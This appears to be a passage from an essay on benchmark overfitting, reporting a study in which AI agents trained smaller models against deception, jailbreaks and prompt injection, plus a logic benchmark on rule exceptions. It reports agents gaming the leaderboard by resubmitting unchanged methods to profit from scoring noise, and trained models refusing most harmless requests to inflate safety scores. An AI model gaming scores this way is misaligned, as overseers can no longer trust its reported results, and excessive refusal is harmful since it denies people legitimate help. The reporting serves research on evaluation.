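The same problem arises when AI agents do the selecting. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 invent ways of training smaller models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). The agents proposed a method, trained the model with it, saw its scores on several benchmarks, and repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

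For each benchmark, the study measures how much of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score the method closes:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A method that raises a score from 40% to 70% closes half the distance, and one that lowers the score gets a negative value. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these values over three to five benchmarks. Unlike an ordinary average, a geometric mean is zero if any value is zero, so a method that closes 70% of the distance on one benchmark and none on two others would score zero, while one that closes 20% on all three would score 20%.

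One further benchmark for each behaviour was hidden from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. Chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The result was very different when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise for. Against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads, the winning method closed 70.9% of the distance on the benchmark the agents optimised for. It widened the distance by 11.9% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and closed 2.0% of it on a third.

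Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. They used three teams of eight agents, and each team optimised a different benchmark. The agents trained and scored 453 methods in total. The typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the distance on its team's benchmark, depending on the team. On unseen benchmarks, the three winning methods changed the score by less than 3 points on average, with some scores rising and others falling.

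Part of the apparent progress came from models refusing too much, like the detector when it always answers "no boat". A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark of harmful requests. The study rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the distance, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

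This is some of the best evidence for a related idea, that developers should prefer models that do well on several different tests. The benchmarks came from different sources, so a trick that worked on only one of them didn't help. But the study didn't compare the geometric mean with an ordinary average, so the benefit may come from using more benchmarks rather than from rewarding even performance across them.

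The combined score was also a less precise guide among the best methods than among the poor ones. For two behaviours, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested methods from different places on the leaderboard in conversations where another model tried to provoke the bad behaviour. A judge scored the worst moment from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
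| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking. For deception, the top-ranked method did no better than one from the middle. Four methods per behaviour are too few to be sure how improvement varies with rank, but the results fit a familiar pattern in which a measure can separate bad methods from decent ones but can't identify the best.

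Some of the agents came up with selection by luck on their own. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise in the scoring. One such rerun reached the top three of its leaderboard.

### A small gap among the rules that survive

A score gap can also be small because the calculation leaves out the failures. Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, gave eleven language models a logic task that works roughly as follows. A general rule holds with exceptions, such as "boats in a harbour are in the water". The model sees complete or partial descriptions of several harbours and has to write a single definition of the exceptions, such as "boats under repair". The definition is valid if it covers every boat that breaks the rule, and it should also label as few boats as possible. A program then checks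 the definition on five new harbours of the same general kind. (The real task uses abstract objects and relations instead of boats.)

Batzoglou's gap is the number of exceptions per harbour above the minimum that a solver computes. The change in this gap from the old harbours to the new ones is an incomplete measure of how well definitions generalise, because it covers only definitions that are valid on both. An invalid definition has no meaningful count. The table shows the results for the hardest version of the task, in which some facts are missing and a definition has to work whatever they turn out to be.

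| Model | Valid on the original cases | Valid on new cases | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 33% | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96% | 70% | +0.09 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96% | 69% | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 49% | +0.25 |

The gap for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, barely changed, yet two-thirds of its definitions failed on the new cases. Over all three versions of the task, it had the smallest change in gap of any model (+0.56), but its definitions were valid on new cases only 24.8% of the time. Ranking models by this change would put it ahead of DeepSeek-Reasoner, whose definitions were valid 80.6% of the time.

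GPT-5.4's valid definitions had 66 parts on average, compared with about 11 for DeepSeek-Reasoner's, so many of them probably listed the particular circumstances of the cases in the prompt. Such a list keeps the number of exceptions low on those cases but fails when a new case has a circumstance that isn't on it. On problems that several models had solved, definitions longer than Batzoglou's reference solution remained valid 28% of the time, compared with 85% for the others. Among the definitions that remained valid, the gap changed less for the longer ones (+0.52) than for the others (+0.95).
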